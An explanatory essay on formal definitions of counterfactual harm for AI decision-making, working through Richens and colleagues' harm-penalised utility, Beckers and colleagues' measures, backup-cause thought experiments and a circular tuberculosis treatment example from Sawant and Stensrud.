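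Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can do one of these:

- multiply her investment by any number up to 20;
- make a clever trade that adds $10 to her return for certain;
- cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

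An agent that maximises her average return multiplies the investment by 20, so a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. An agent that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, because the trade leaves the market's fluctuations in place. As its aversion to risk grows, it shrinks the investment and finally cancels it. An agent that maximises V, with leaving the investment alone as the default, multiplies it by 20 when λ is below about 12 and makes the clever trade when λ is higher. It never cancels the investment, because it doesn't count losses the market would have caused anyway as harm it has done.

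They also apply the penalty to clinical data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The best dose is 19.3 mg a day with λ = 0 and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. They find that a somewhat lower dose can reduce the expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment effect by only 2%.

Richens and colleagues prove that training an agent on human feedback that marks harmful actions down can fail to produce the same behaviour. For any objective that scores only the context, the action and the outcome, the environment can change so that the best-scoring policy does needless harm, even if the agent retrains afterwards. This holds as long as the person's preferences depend at least partly on outcomes. Harm is needless if another action would have been at least as good for the person and less harmful. Maximising V never leads to needless harm when λ is above 0, but this guarantee covers harm only as their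 formula measures it, so it depends on the formula measuring harm correctly.

### What the agent does when there is a backup

Richens and colleagues don't work out what V implies in the cases with backup causes, but the calculation is short. Suppose an agent cares only about Bob's utility and the penalty, and the default is not doing the act. Each cell gives V for acting, then for holding back. In the case of the car that can steer into a fence, Bob's utility is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stationary car and 1 if he is unhurt.

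| Choice | V, all paths open | V, path to the backup blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the clubs that Eve would have stolen anyway | 0 or 0 | −λ or 0 |
| Take $1 before Eve takes $2 | 1 or 0 | 1 − λ or 0 |
| Shoot the captive | 1 or 0 | 1 − λ or 0 |
| Steer into the fence | 0.5 or 0 | 0.5 − 0.5λ or 0 |

When all paths are open, the agent is indifferent between stealing Bob's clubs and leaving him alone. Increasing λ makes no difference, because the harm it multiplies is 0. If the agent has any other reason to want the clubs, it steals them. When the path is blocked, the agent leaves the clubs alone for any λ above 0.

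But once λ is above 1, blocking the path also makes the agent refuse the merciful shot and the swerve, so it lets Eve torture Bob to death and drives him into the stationary car. No value of λ makes the agent both leave Bob's dollar alone and shoot him to spare him the torture, because the rows for the two cases are identical.

The threshold is 1 in these cases only because the lesser damage is exactly half of the greater. In general, let u be the person's utility if the agent acts, w the utility if the backup does its damage, and m the utility if neither happens. With the path blocked, the agent acts if and only if

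λ < (u − w) / (m − u)

The earlier figures give a threshold of (90 − 40) / (100 − 90) = 5 for the firefighter who breaks a man's wrist while saving him from a burning car, and 3 for Jim, who breaks an arm that Joe would have torn off. Richens and colleagues try λ = 10 and λ = 100 for the drug and say that a relatively large λ is appropriate in medicine. A rescue robot that used λ = 10 with the path to the backup blocked would leave the man in the car.

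Richens and colleagues could answer that we should leave all paths open for the firefighter, as they do for the merciful shot. That gives the right result, but the designer or the robot must then sort rescues from thefts before calculating anything, and most of the moral judgement goes into that sorting.

Beckers and colleagues compare actions by their expected harm, sometimes with weighted probabilities, rather than subtracting a penalty from utility. On their definition, holding back can also be a harm. If Alice doesn't shoot, Bob's utility is 0, and it would have been 1 if she had, so holding back harms him by 1. Shooting him also harms him by 1, so an agent that minimises harm is indifferent. In general, acting harms him by m − u and holding back harms him by u − w (if the default is at least m), so this agent behaves exactly like one that maximises V with the path blocked and λ = 1.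 It rescues the man in the car and leaves Bob's clubs alone, but it is indifferent about the fence.

Minimising *strict* harm works better. Beckers and colleagues mention that we could measure it by setting the harm to 0 wherever their third clause fails. Shooting the captive and steering into the fence then do no strict harm, but holding back does, so the agent shoots and swerves. It still leaves the clubs alone, because stealing them makes Bob no better off than he would have been with Eve. Its one questionable choice is to take Bob's dollar, which might even be right if the agent gave the dollar back afterwards, but a thief keeps it.

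### Two agents with one victim

None of these formulas deters the assassins in Two Shooters. Suppose that each is an AI agent that gets a reward g for firing. Its score for firing is g + W − λh, where W is the victim's well-being. If each agent is certain that the other will fire, W is 40 whatever it does, and h is 0 whether or not the designer blocks a path. Firing scores g more than not firing, so both agents fire for any reward above 0.

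The penalty does have some effect if the agents are uncertain. Let p be the probability that the other agent fires. Firing then lowers the victim's expected well-being by 60 × (1 − p) and does the same amount of expected harm, so an agent fires only if

g > 60 × (1 − p) × (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the agent fires only if the reward exceeds 660 when the other agent is certain to hold its fire, or 66 when the probability p that the other agent fires is 0.9. For a reward of 5, it fires once it is more than about 99.2% sure of the other shot. Two such agents may therefore both fire, or both hold their fire, if each expects the other to do the same. A higher λ raises the confidence they need, but they still fire if they are sure enough of the other shot.

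Beckers and colleagues add up harm across victims, as when a policy affects a whole population. But their test suggests a way to deter both assassins, because the two shots together cause the death and each is, in Halpern's phrase, "part of a cause". A designer could penalise an agent for the whole harm whenever its act is part of a cause of that harm. Each assassin would then lose 60λ by firing, however sure it was that the other would fire. In Late Shooter, the agent that fires into a dead body would lose nothing, because its shot is not part of any cause of the death.

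This would be harsh on some groups. If a hundred agents vote on a harmful policy and it passes with exactly the votes it needs, each agent that voted for it gets the full penalty. That seems fine for deterrence, since any one of them could have stopped it, but it would be a poor basis for dividing compensation, because the penalties would add up to many times the harm.

### Which definition researchers use

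Recent work on AI and on statistical decision rules mostly uses the but-for comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, which Richens co-authored, measures harm against a baseline decision. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe the same comparison as common in the literature. They cite, among others, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2024) on learning treatment policies and Fava (2024) on predicting who gains and who loses from a treatment.

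Beckers and colleagues review a debate about precision medicine that rests on the same definition. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating a patient if treatment raises the average chance of recovery. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want to give more weight to patients who would die if treated but recover if not. Their proposal amounts to treating only if the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm, which is the rule that the harm-penalised utility gives for a case with two options and two outcomes. Beckers and colleagues therefore think their objections to Richens and colleagues apply here too.

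The but-for comparison is simple to state and takes little computation once the model is known, but it is harder to find out what an agent's own model implies about harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that observers can't infer this from the agent's behaviour alone. In a simpler example from the paper, two models match in everything an observer sees but diverge later. A medical AI chooses between two treatments, and both models give the same predictions for how each treatment affects blood pressure and disease. Doctors then use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one model, the first treatment now succeeds in 20% of cases and the second in 80%, while in the other the rates are 80% and 40%. A harm-averse agent could therefore have a perfect record in testing and then choose the worse treatment, because its model of what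 would have happened was wrong.

### Three treatments that go round in a circle

The comparison also causes trouble when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud show this with an invented tuberculosis example, adapted from known puzzles about dice that beat each other in a circle. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects). The patients start with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not become active.

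| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 in 6 die (rank 1), and 5 in 6 still have latent tuberculosis (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 2), and half recover with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5 in 6 develop multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 3), and 1 in 6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

Again, trials only set limits on the share of patients who would do better on one option than on another. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between half and two thirds of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for a share in the same range. But going untreated is better than taking weak antibiotics for between two thirds and five sixths. If a patient's outcomes on the three options are independent, the figures are about 58%, 58% and 69%.

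A doctor who changes treatment whenever the change would help more patients than it harms will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud trace this cycle to counting patients without considering how much each one gains or loses. Strong antibiotics save one patient in six from death, but the rule gives this no more weight than sparing someone the side effects of a cure. If a harm counts more than twice as much as a benefit, the cycle stops, because the rule never recommends either of the first two changes.

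They recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which always produces a consistent ranking and needs only the averages that trials provide. But the ranking depends on the utilities chosen. They give two sets of utilities that both respect the order of the outcomes but rank the three options in opposite orders. Expected utility also can't distinguish the two treatments that both save 80% of patients.

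The harm-penalised utility takes the size of gains and losses into account, and with a fixed default it gives each option a single number, so it can't rank the options in a circle. But its ranking depends on the default. If the utility of an outcome is its rank, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. With no treatment as the default, and independent outcomes, the expected harm is 0 for no treatment, 0.69 for weak antibiotics and 0.83 for strong ones, so no treatment ranks first. If either antibiotic is the default instead, that antibiotic ranks first.

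Suppose, then, that the default is always the current standard of care. The default does no harm relative to itself, so an agent that maximises V changes treatment only if the new one has a higher expected utility. Each change raises expected utility, so the agent can never return to a treatment it has left. In the tuberculosis example, where the expected utilities are equal, it keeps giving whichever treatment it started with.
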